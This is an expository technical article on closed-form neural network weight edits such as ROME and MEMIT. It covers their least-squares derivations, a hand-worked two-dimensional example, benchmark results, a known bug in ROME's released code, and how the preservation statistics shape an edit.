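# Closed-form weight edits as fixes for model behaviour, and what their objectives leave unconstrained

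## What a closed-form weight edit is and why it is used to fix behaviour

A closed-form weight edit replaces one or a few of a trained neural network's weight matrices with new values computed from a formula, without further training. The formula is the exact solution of a least-squares problem. Researchers use these edits to change what a language model outputs about a person or place, and to alter or remove concepts in image generators.

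*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). In its opening example, a GPT language model continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", and the editor wants it to say "Paris" instead. ROME makes this change by adding a correction to one matrix in one layer, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. All other weights, the vocabulary and the architecture stay the same. The edited model file is the same size as before, and anyone who runs it gets the new answer without adding a line about Paris to the prompt.

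The edit changes less than the English wording of the request suggests. A sentence that goes the other way, from Seattle to its iconic landmark, relies on a separate association, and Meng and colleagues note that changing both takes two edits.

### Matrices, layers and memories

A weight matrix W is a grid of numbers that turns an input vector k (a list of numbers) into an output vector W k. The same matrix is applied to every input, so changing W to get a new output for one k will usually change the outputs for other inputs too. Most of the technical work on these edits is about limiting those side effects.

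GPT models are transformers, stacks of layers that carry one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Each layer adds two contributions to that vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector on its own. The MLP consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them:

m = W_proj σ(W_fc x)

Here x is the normalised vector that enters the block, W_fc expands it into a longer vector, σ suppresses negative entries, and W_proj maps the result back to the original width. ROME edits only W_proj. The vector that enters W_proj at the last token of "Space Needle" is the *key* for that subject, and the desired output for that key is the *target value*. If an editor can find a target value that leads the later layers to "Paris", the remaining step is to change W_proj so that it maps the key to that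 value.

Meng and colleagues chose this site after an experiment in which they added noise to the subject's name and then restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name did much to recover the right answer, and the MLPs accounted for most of that effect.

The idea of a matrix as a store of keys and values is fifty years older than ROME. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of vectors by multiplying each value by its key, which gives a grid of products, and adding up the grids. With two pairs, and keys of length one, the memory is

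M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

and multiplying it by the first key gives

M k₁ = v₁ + v₂(k₂ᵀk₁).

k₂ᵀk₁ measures how much the two keys overlap. It is zero when the keys are at right angles, and the memory then returns v₁ exactly. Otherwise the output also contains some of v₂, which Kohonen called crosstalk. In *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, Anderson (1972) arrived at much the same linear model starting from neurons, with the strength of a connection changing in proportion to the product of the activity on its two sides.

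A year later, Kohonen and Matti Ruohonen (1973) replaced the plain sum with a least-squares fit, which chooses the matrix W that minimises the squared difference between its output for each key and the correct value, summed over all pairs. Recall is perfect if no key is a linear combination of the others; otherwise W k is approximately v. Because this sum of squares is a quadratic function of the entries of W, its minimum solves a set of linear equations, W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ, where K and V hold the keys and values as columns. "Closed form" means solving these equations directly instead of approaching the minimum in small steps.

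Applying this to a transformer relies on a hypothesis. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) points out that MLP blocks have almost the same mathematical form as a key-value memory, with one key and one value for each neuron. ROME uses a coarser version, in which the whole activation vector is the key and the whole of W_proj is the memory. Its derivation also requires W_proj to be the least-squares solution for everything the model already stores. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) explicitly assumes that pretraining has left the matrix at that optimum, although nothing in ordinary training enforces this.

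One more term is needed. A matrix has *rank one* if it is the product a bᵀ of a single column a and a single row bᵀ. Add such a matrix to W and the output for any key k becomes

W k + a(bᵀk).

The edit moves every output along the same direction a, by an amount proportional to bᵀk, where k is the key. In the Space Needle edit, a runs from the old value to the new one. The formula sets b so that bᵀk equals one for the Space Needle's key and is small on average over a sample of ordinary text. Any other key that overlaps with b also has its output moved towards Paris, even if it has nothing to do with the Space Needle. Although the correction is rank one, it can change every entry of the matrix.

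Image generators can be edited in a different place, their *cross-attention* layers. A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by a prompt. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector, its embedding c, and the cross-attention layers bring these embeddings into the image. Each layer multiplies c by two matrices, W_K and W_V. It compares W_K c with vectors from the unfinished image to determine how much weight each token gets in each part of the picture, then uses those weights to average the vectors W_V c. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) chose to edit W_K and W_V in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* because W_K c and W_V c depend only on the text and stay the same at every denoising step.

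The literature on attention calls W_K c a "key" and W_V c a "value". But from here on, "key" always means the vector that enters the edited matrix. For an image generator, that vector is the text embedding c, and both W_K c and W_V c are outputs for which the editor sets a target.

### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

An edit is usually expected to do more than make the model produce "Paris" after one particular string of words. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues explain the requirements with an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball.

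*Efficacy* is how often the edited model gives the requested output on the prompt used for the edit, so "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" should now lead to "baseball". *Generalisation* is how often the edit holds when the same request is worded differently, such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" *Specificity* is how often outputs about other subjects, especially similar ones, stay the same. For example, the model should still say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball. The same paper also checks fluency, because an edit that makes the model answer "baseball baseball baseball" has not fixed it.

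The same demands apply to text-to-image models. Orgad and colleagues edit a model so that the prompt "a pack of roses" produces blue roses. "A vase of roses" should then produce blue roses too, while the flowers in "a poppy field" should stay red.

A method can do very well on one of these counts by failing another, as happened in the ROME experiments. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a test set of false statements, and used 2,000 of its records to test several editing methods on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

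| Editor on GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Plain fine-tuning installs the new fact but also applies it to most of the neighbours. Capping how far each weight may move protects the neighbours, but the edit then fails on about half of the paraphrases. ROME does well on all three measures in the table, which largely explains why it attracted attention. The scoring is lenient, though, because an edit counts as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else.

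### Why people reach for an edit

One reason to use closed-form edits is that they are fast. A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one GPU, once the statistics on ordinary text have been stored. Orgad and colleagues edit all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion in about 0.4 seconds, changing 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

Closed-form edits also need little data. According to *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (2025), a ROME edit needs only one example and changes at most 1% of the parameters, while light forms of fine-tuning need hundreds of examples or more.

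A weight edit also persists, so a company that serves an image generator may want to use one to correct an outdated or stereotyped assumption without relying on each user to spell out the correction. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) add that when a model is released openly, anyone who has the code can easily switch off a safety filter applied to its output, while a change to the weights is harder to get around. They also doubt that careful selection of training data is enough, because retraining is expensive, its effects are hard to predict, and removing one kind of undesired content can expose another.

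*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) compares how editing and later fine-tuning change a model's internal activations. It finds that an edit produces a small, local shift, while fine-tuning shifts a wider range of layers and can overwrite the edit. Someone who fine-tunes an edited model for another purpose therefore has to test the edit again.

The alternatives differ in what they change, and *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares them at length. Fine-tuning adjusts weights by gradient descent on examples of the wanted behaviour, which takes more computation and can erode unrelated abilities. A system prompt, the operator's standing instruction placed before the user's text, changes only the input, so it has to accompany every conversation, and its effect varies with its phrasing. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations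 while it runs. This takes little computation and is easy to undo, but *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) points out that the vector acts all the time, not only in the relevant context.

Steering and weight editing are closely related. *Scalpel and Brush* describes an edit to columns of an MLP's output matrix as a steering vector that is applied when a neuron activates. The rank-one formula can be read in a similar way, with a as the steering vector and bᵀk as its scale, which can take any value. Factual edits don't strictly require new weights either. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) presents MEGA, a steering method that makes strong edits on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B without changing the weights. Unlike steering, a weight edit stores the change in the model file.

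### How the methods developed

This line of work began with image generators. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treated a layer of a generator as an associative memory and overwrote single entries in it. In a model trained on photographs of churches, the edit made trees grow out of the towers. In a model of horses, a user could paste a rider's helmet onto one horse's head and mark a few other heads, and the model would then generate horses with hats. Each edit took about eight seconds. Bau and colleagues derived the rank-one update for a purely linear layer, but the layers they edited contained nonlinear steps for which no closed form exists, so they used the formula to fix the direction of the change and found the rest by optimisation. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the approach to image classifiers, for example to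 make a network treat wooden wheels as ordinary ones.

ROME brought the closed-form edit to language models in 2022. No nonlinearity follows W_proj in its MLP block, so the formula applies exactly. ROME still has to search for the target value, which it does with a short run of gradient descent while the model's weights are frozen. Later that year, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers and handles thousands of facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as versions of one objective, which combines memorising the new association with preserving the old ones. ROME imposes the new association as a strict equation, whereas MEMIT includes it in the sum of squares and so trades off fitting it against preserving the old ones.

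In 2023 researchers again applied the technique to image models. Orgad and colleagues' method, TIME, moves the projections of an underspecified prompt such as "a pack of roses" towards those of "a pack of blue roses". Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota and colleagues, makes many changes together and lets the editor supply a preserve list, a set of concepts whose projections should not change. An edit takes less than a minute and can erase an artist's style, balance the gender and race of people shown in a profession, or reduce nudity.

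These later uses differ greatly from changing the address of a building. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, an essay on whether editing could make AI systems safer, describes a hypothetical chatbot that should not help users find poisonous mushrooms. The editors list the species, their habitats and their locations, and scramble every association. They want to change the chatbot's behaviour, but they specify the edit as a list of facts, so the chatbot could still talk someone into careless foraging or work from a document on mushrooms that a user pastes in.

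The Space Needle request is reduced in the same way before any formula is applied. The final calculation uses only one key, one target value and some statistics about other keys. It doesn't include the paraphrases, the other landmarks of Seattle or the directions a tourist would need, so if the model gets these right, it is because of how the network is built. The solution is exact for the objective as written, so it matters what that objective contains.

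## Computing an edit to a language model

ROME turns the Space Needle request into a new weight matrix in four steps. It picks a layer, computes a key k∗ for the subject, searches for a target value v∗ that makes the model output "Paris", and solves for the change ΔW. Only the last step has a closed form. MEMIT uses the same steps but a different formula for the last one.

### Picking a layer

Meng and colleagues call their experiment with noise in the subject's name *causal tracing*. They took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and ran the model on each in three ways. In the normal run, the correct next token had an average probability of 27.0%. In the second run, they added noise three times as large as the embeddings' standard deviation to the embeddings of the subject's name, and the probability fell to 8.5%. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one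 internal state to its value from the normal run. The resulting rise in probability measures how much that state contributes to recall.

Restoring the state at the last token of the name in layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. To compare MLPs with attention, the experimenters restored the outputs of one type or the other in ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring them in a single layer had almost no effect. At that token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. The MLP effect centres on layer 18, the layer that ROME edits.

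These are averages, and some subjects differ. When GPT-2 XL predicts where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the hidden state at "Mitsubishi" is decisive and the one at "Electric" matters little. ROME still takes its key from the last token of every subject.

Meng and colleagues also tried edits at many combinations of layer and token. Edits at the last token of the subject worked best, and generalisation peaked at layer 18. Such a sweep does not require tracing, and *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses one to choose the best of nine candidate layers for ROME. Researchers disagree about whether tracing results predict where an edit will work.

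### The key

The subject's key varies with the text before the name, so ROME uses an average:

k∗ = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject, each xⱼ is a short random text generated by the model, and k(xⱼ + s) is the vector that enters W_proj when the model processes xⱼ followed by s. Meng and colleagues give N as 50 in their main text, but their implementation notes list 20 prefixes, ten of five tokens and ten of ten tokens. Without prefixes, ROME's overall score on CounterFact (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity) drops from 89.2 to 86.1. Using longer prefixes or more of them makes almost no difference.

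The key does not depend on the relation, because a GPT model processes text from left to right and the words after "Space Needle" cannot affect the vector at "Needle". "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle was built in" therefore produce the same key and, after the edit, the same new output from W_proj. The edit is active whenever the name appears, whichever relation follows it.

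### The target value

The target value has to make the model say "Paris" when asked for the location, without spoiling everything else that the model says about the Space Needle. ROME looks for the vector z that minimises

(1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z[o∗ | xⱼ + p] + D_KL( P_z[· | p′] ‖ P[· | p′] )

P is the unedited model's probability, and P_z is the probability when z overwrites the MLP's output at the last token of the name. The first term is small when the new answer o∗ is likely after the prompt p, averaged over the random prefixes. The second term penalises changes in how the model continues p′, "Space Needle is a", using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Implementations multiply this penalty by a constant that the editor sets.

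The second term is a penalty meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call *essence drift*, in which the model gets the new fact right but misdescribes what the subject is. It doesn't always work. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. The penalty covers only one prompt about the subject, so the loss has no term for the tower's height, its architect or the year it opened.

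No formula gives the best z, because z affects the answer through all the later layers. ROME instead searches for z by gradient descent, taking at most 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.5 and stopping early if the loss reaches 0.05. The loss is not convex, so the z it finds may not be the best one and can depend on the starting point and the stopping rule. *AnyEdit++* (2026), which adapts MEMIT to long passages of text, still uses 20 steps and a learning rate of 0.5.

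The search also takes most of the running time. When Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, finding the target vectors took 6.54 hours, and inserting them into the weights took 0.90 hours.

Running the search to a low loss tends to give edited facts a much higher probability than facts learned in pretraining. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) report that the unedited GPT-2 XL gave known facts an average probability of 0.39, while facts edited with an exact constraint like ROME's averaged 0.98. They propose stopping the search as soon as the new answer is the most likely token under every prefix. This lowered the average for edited facts to 0.47 and halved the time per edit.

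### Solving for the rank-one update

With k∗ and v∗ fixed, ROME computes the change to the matrix from a least-squares problem with one strict condition. Let the columns of K be the keys already in use and the columns of V their values. The problem is to find the ΔW that

minimises ½‖(W + ΔW)K − V‖² subject to (W + ΔW)k∗ = v∗.

The method of Lagrange multipliers handles the condition by subtracting Λᵀ((W + ΔW)k∗ − v∗) from the quantity to minimise, where Λ is an unknown vector. Setting the derivative with respect to the matrix to zero gives

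(W + ΔW)KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ.

If W was already the least-squares solution for the old pairs, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting this equation removes V, which is fortunate because nobody knows the values that pretraining stored. Writing C for KKᵀ, what remains is ΔW C = Λk∗ᵀ. C is symmetric, so if it has an inverse,

ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ.

To find Λ, put this back into the condition. The new output for k∗ is Wk∗ + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗, which must equal v∗, and therefore

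Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

The numerator is the *residual*, the difference between the desired output and the old matrix's output. The denominator is a single number. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the edit, because the constant cancels, so ROME has no setting for balancing the new fact against the old ones.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* avoids the assumption about W by replacing V with WK, the outputs that the current matrix gives. W fits these outputs exactly, so the same formula follows without any claim about what pretraining achieved. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) derives the update in a third way, from random input vectors with the same second-moment statistics as the keys. Among rank-one changes that send k∗ to v∗, ROME's moves the outputs for those inputs least on average.

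To estimate C, one runs ordinary text through the model once and stores the result. Meng and colleagues describe a sample of 100,000 key vectors from Wikipedia, taken at every token and not only at names. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) reports that MEMIT uses 44 million tokens in practice, which takes tens of hours for a model with several edited layers. C is invertible once the sample contains as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL. The inputs that C protects depend on the text in the sample.

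### An example in two dimensions

A matrix with one row and two columns is small enough to work out by hand. Take

W = (1, 0), C = diag(4, 1), k∗ = (1, 1), v∗ = 3.

In C, the average squared size of ordinary keys is four times as large along the first input direction as along the second. The old matrix gives Wk∗ = 1, so the residual is 2.

The inverse of C is diag(¼, 1), which makes C⁻¹k∗ = (0.25, 1). Its product with k∗ is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so Λ = 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. The update is

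ΔW = 1.6 × (0.25, 1) = (0.4, 1.6)

and the new matrix is (1.4, 1.6). For the key (1, 1) it gives 1.4 + 1.6 = 3, exactly as required.

Any change whose two entries add up to 2 would meet the condition. ROME puts four times as much of the change on the second input as on the first, because ordinary keys use the second less. The squared change in the outputs for old keys, ΔW C ΔWᵀ, is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2. With an even split, (1, 1), it would be 5.

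The edit changes outputs little on average, but it changes some of them a great deal. The output for the key (0, 1) rises from 0 to 1.6, while the output for (4, −1) stays at 4. If (0, 1) belonged to another landmark in Seattle, the calculation would treat it like any other key that contributed to C.

### An inconsistency in the released code

The denominator in ROME's formula can cause serious trouble. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, investigated why some single edits left a model repeating one word. They traced the fault to the released code, which used the averaged key k∗ in some places and the key of the bare prompt, without a prefix, in others. Calling the bare key k₀, the code computed

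ΔW = (v∗ − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk₀).

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same fault and measured it. The denominator's average absolute value was 9.60 for normal edits to GPT-2 XL and 0.04 for edits that broke the model. The numerator for the damaging edits was only about twice its usual size, so it was mainly the small denominator that made the updates very large. The worst of these edits raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 69 to about 26,000.

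In nearly all of these cases on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single word at the start of the prompt. The first token of a text has unusual internal vectors in these models, so k₀ was far from the average over prefixed texts. Llama-2 is mostly unaffected because its tokenizer puts a special token before every input.

The faulty update still satisfies its condition, because multiplying the edited matrix by k₀ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v∗. Checking the output for the edited key would therefore not reveal that the update has ruined the model.

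Using k∗ throughout removes the huge updates. In tests of 5,000 separate edits on GPT-J, the corrected version raised generalisation from 96.3% to 99.1% and specificity from 75.8% to 80.6%. Using the bare key throughout also removes them, but generalisation on GPT-2 XL is then only 88.7%, compared with 95.8% with averaged keys. On the cases that had broken GPT-2 XL, however, Yang and colleagues found that the corrected edit took effect only 5% of the time, because the test prompts began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. When they put a random prefix in front of the prompt, the edit took effect every time.

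### MEMIT's formula for many edits

Because MEMIT fits the new pairs in the same sum of squares as the old ones, it can take many at once. Let K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ the new ones. The edited matrix minimises

‖(W + ΔW)K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖(W + ΔW)K₁ − V₁‖².

The normal equations for this problem are

(W + ΔW)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ.

As with ROME, assume that W is already optimal for the old pairs, so that WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ, and subtract. With C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ and R = V₁ − WK₁, the matrix of residuals, the result is

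ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

This ΔW can have rank up to the number of edits. The optimality assumption is again unnecessary, because penalising changes to the current outputs WK₀ gives the same formula.

Here the scale of C₀ does matter. Nobody knows how many keys pretraining stored, so Meng and colleagues set C₀ = λE[kkᵀ], where E[kkᵀ] is the average over sampled keys and λ is a weight the editor chooses. Increasing λ preserves the old outputs better but makes the fit to the new ones worse. In their tests on GPT-J, specificity and fluency rose steadily with λ while efficacy and generalisation fell, and the combined score peaked at a λ of around 10,000. They chose 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still describes 15,000 as a common choice.

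Return to the two-dimensional example and let C₀ = diag(4, 1), with λ already included. Adding k∗k∗ᵀ, whose four entries are all 1, gives a matrix with rows (5, 1) and (1, 2). Its determinant is 9 and its inverse is one ninth of the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying k∗ᵀ by this inverse gives (1/9, 4/9), so

ΔW = 2 × (1/9, 4/9) ≈ (0.22, 0.89).

This change points in the same direction as ROME's but is shorter. It raises the output for k∗ by 1.11 instead of the requested 2, so the output reaches 2.11 rather than 3, but the error on old keys falls from 3.2 to about 0.99.

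For a single edit, MEMIT makes only a fraction s/(1 + s) of the requested change, where s = k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k∗. In the example, s is 1.25, so the fraction is 5/9. If λ were ten times larger, s would be 0.125 and the fraction would be 1/9.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for a real model. Over the sampled keys, the average of kᵀE[kkᵀ]⁻¹k always equals the number of entries in a key, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL. With λ = 15,000, a key with this average value has s = 0.43, and a single layer would make about 30% of the requested change. The value for a particular name's key can be well above or below the average.

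### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT edits several layers rather than one. On GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where tracing found that the MLPs mattered most. MEMIT searches for a target once, at layer 8, by finding a vector δ to add to the hidden state there. The hidden state is the running total of all contributions so far, not just the MLP's output. The GPT-J implementation caps the length of δ at three quarters of the hidden state's length.

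MEMIT then works upwards from layer 3. At each layer l, it divides the remaining gap at layer 8 by the number of layers left to edit, including l, which is 8 − l + 1. It solves for ΔW with that share as the residual, changes the weights, and runs the model again to get new keys and a new gap. The update at layer 3 therefore targets a sixth of the gap, the update at layer 4 targets a fifth of what is left, and the update at layer 8 targets all that remains, with no later edit to correct any shortfall.

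Meng and colleagues spread the edit over several layers so that each matrix would change only a little. In their ablations, editing more of the critical layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* finds that the benefit depends on batch size. Editing a single layer with MEMIT worked for batches of up to 1,024 facts on GPT-2 XL and 4,096 on GPT-J, and spreading the edit helped with larger batches. On Llama-2-7B, spreading it didn't help even with large batches.

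The equal shares are a rule of thumb, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*. They inserted each layer's share into the running model on its own and recorded how much the probability of the new answer rose. It rose by nearly 1 with the last layer's share and by less than 0.1 with the first layer's. Part of that difference is expected, because the first layer receives only a small fraction of the change and MEMIT never uses it alone. It is more telling that a target found by a separate search at an early layer points in a different direction from the one MEMIT passes down from the top, and that the two diverge more with each layer further from the top. Li and colleagues recommend editing only the first and last critical layers, with a separate search for each.

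### Exact and approximate fitting

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* treats the choice between ROME's hard condition and MEMIT's soft one as independent of the spreading over layers. It fills the gap between the two methods with EMMET, a version of ROME for batches. EMMET minimises the change to old outputs while requiring every new key to produce its target exactly:

ΔW = R(K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹.

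The matrix in brackets reduces to ROME's denominator when there is only one edit. With many edits, it has an inverse only if the new keys are linearly independent, since the same key can't map to two different targets.

ROME and MEMIT perform similarly when each edits one fact in one layer. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 97.9% for generalisation and 75.3% for specificity, and MEMIT scored 97.9% and 75.2%. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT scored lower than ROME for generalisation (91.7% against 96.7%) but higher for specificity (82.8% against 80.8%), which is the trade-off the formulas predict. The paper explains the similarity by noting that k∗ is an average over random prefixes, so matching the target exactly at k∗ helps little when real prompts produce slightly different keys.

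In batches of up to 10,000 edits, EMMET and MEMIT again perform almost alike, but this comparison says less about exactness than it appears to. The bracketed matrix is often so close to having no inverse that the computation becomes unstable, and the implementation adds αI to it, with α = 0.1 and I the identity matrix. MEMIT's formula can also take the form

ΔW = R(I + K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹,

which differs from the stabilised EMMET only in having 1 in place of α. Rescaling C₀ removes even that difference: EMMET with preservation weight λ gives the same update as MEMIT with weight αλ, a tenth as large. The paper found that both methods reach the same peak score and that EMMET needs a larger weight to get there, as this identity implies. With the stabiliser in place, EMMET is no longer exact.

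MEMIT's formula makes only part of the requested change, but MEMIT still succeeds on nearly every fact, probably because the overshoot in the target search makes up for the shortfall. In the 2025 experiments by Gupta and colleagues, new facts on GPT-2 XL had a probability of 0.98 after exact edits and 0.65 after MEMIT edits. When the search stopped as soon as the new answer was the most likely token, the probability was 0.47 after exact edits but only 0.14 after MEMIT edits, well below the 0.39 for a fact the model had learned in training. Anyone who stops the search earlier may therefore also need to lower λ.

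Sometimes the overshoot is not enough for an edit to succeed. In *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 edits at once and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer became the most likely next token. One pass of MEMIT on GPT-2 XL succeeded for 79.0% of the facts. They then repeated the whole procedure on the edited model, which raised the figure to 99.7% after four passes. Most of the gain came from repeating the weight update, since the targets barely improved.

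The small example behaves the same way. Each pass closes 5/9 of the remaining gap, so two passes make 80% of the change and four make 96%, and the matrix approaches ROME's solution. Repeating the edit therefore removes the protection that the soft condition provided. In the experiment on GPT-2 XL, specificity fell from 75.0% to 68.7% over the four passes. On Llama-2-7B, a second pass of MEMIT broke the model, and efficacy dropped from 91.7% to 14.3%.

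Edits in the same batch can also interfere with each other. Chen and colleagues show that the overlap between two separately computed updates is the product of a factor from the keys and a factor from the residuals, so it is zero when the residuals are at right angles. Each residual comes from a separate search, so they cannot compare residuals during the search. Instead, they add a penalty that pushes most entries of each residual towards zero, which makes overlaps less likely. They report gains over plain MEMIT with 2,000 simultaneous edits on three models. The penalty reduces one kind of interference, but if the keys for two facts overlap, each update still adds some of its residual to the other fact's output, as in Kohonen's crosstalk. Residuals at right angles only ensure that this addition does not directly oppose the intended change.

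### The original results

The first evaluations date from 2022 and used models with at most 20 billion parameters. For ROME, Meng and colleagues made 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, restoring the original weights between edits. Efficacy was 100.0% and generalisation was 96.4%. Specificity was 75.4%, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model, so the model already made most of the errors on neighbouring subjects before the edit.

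Results were more mixed for text generated by the edited models. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, and it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and models fine-tuned under a cap on weight changes, over 50 edited facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

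Meng and colleagues mainly tested how MEMIT scales. They inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J. On zsRE, an answer counts only if it is the model's top choice, a stricter rule than CounterFact's.

| Editor on GPT-J, 10,000 zsRE facts | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
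| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

ROME's row reflects 10,000 successive changes to one matrix, which destroyed the model. MEMIT's good specificity score is weak evidence, because each question concerns a random unrelated fact, and GPT-J answered only 27% of those correctly before any edits. CounterFact's specificity questions instead concern subjects similar to the edited one. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts from that set, efficacy was 98.9% and generalisation 88.6%, while specificity had fallen from 83.5% to 73.7%. For small batches, ROME generalised better than MEMIT but had slightly lower specificity, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's hard condition.

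They also tried two practical updates on GPT-J. One inserted the results of the November 2022 US elections, with 100% efficacy and 94% generalisation. The other added the constellation of each of 289 stars, which raised the model's accuracy from 53% to 86%.

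## Choosing what the edit must preserve

In ROME and MEMIT, the matrix C alone represents what the model should keep. The editor doesn't list facts to preserve, so the text used to compute C determines what the formula protects.

### What the preservation term measures

The preservation term is the squared change in the matrix's outputs, summed over the sampled keys. With those keys as the columns of K₀, it is ‖ΔW K₀‖². For any matrix A, the sum of the squared entries equals the trace of AAᵀ (the sum of its diagonal entries), so

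‖ΔW K₀‖² = tr(ΔW K₀K₀ᵀ ΔWᵀ) = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ).

The right-hand side depends on the text sample only through C, so two samples with the same C lead to the same edit, even if they have no key in common. For example, the keys (2, 0) and (0, 1) give C = diag(4, 1), and so do (1.41, 0.71) and (1.41, −0.71), up to rounding. ROME's update in the two-dimensional example, (0.4, 1.6), changes the outputs for the first pair by 0.8 and 1.6, and for the second pair by 1.70 and −0.57. The squares of these changes add up to 3.2 for each pair, so the objective has the same value for both.

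C is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of length one, with eigenvalues c₁, c₂, … that are never negative. In these terms,

tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = Σᵢ cᵢ ‖ΔW uᵢ‖².

The eigenvalue cᵢ is the sum or average of the sampled keys' squared components along uᵢ. The objective therefore penalises the same change more along directions where these components are larger.

The choice of what to preserve strongly affects the edit, as the example shows. The old matrix is still W = (1, 0), and the requested output for the key (1, 1) is 3.

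| C | ΔW | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| diag(4, 1) | (0.4, 1.6) | 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| diag(1, 4) | (1.6, 0.4) | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Identity | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Swapping the two entries of C swaps the two entries of the update, and the larger change is in the rarer direction both times. If the identity replaces C, ROME penalizes changes in every direction equally and makes the smallest possible change to the weights. All three edits meet the request exactly, so they score the same on a test of efficacy.

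### What C leaves out

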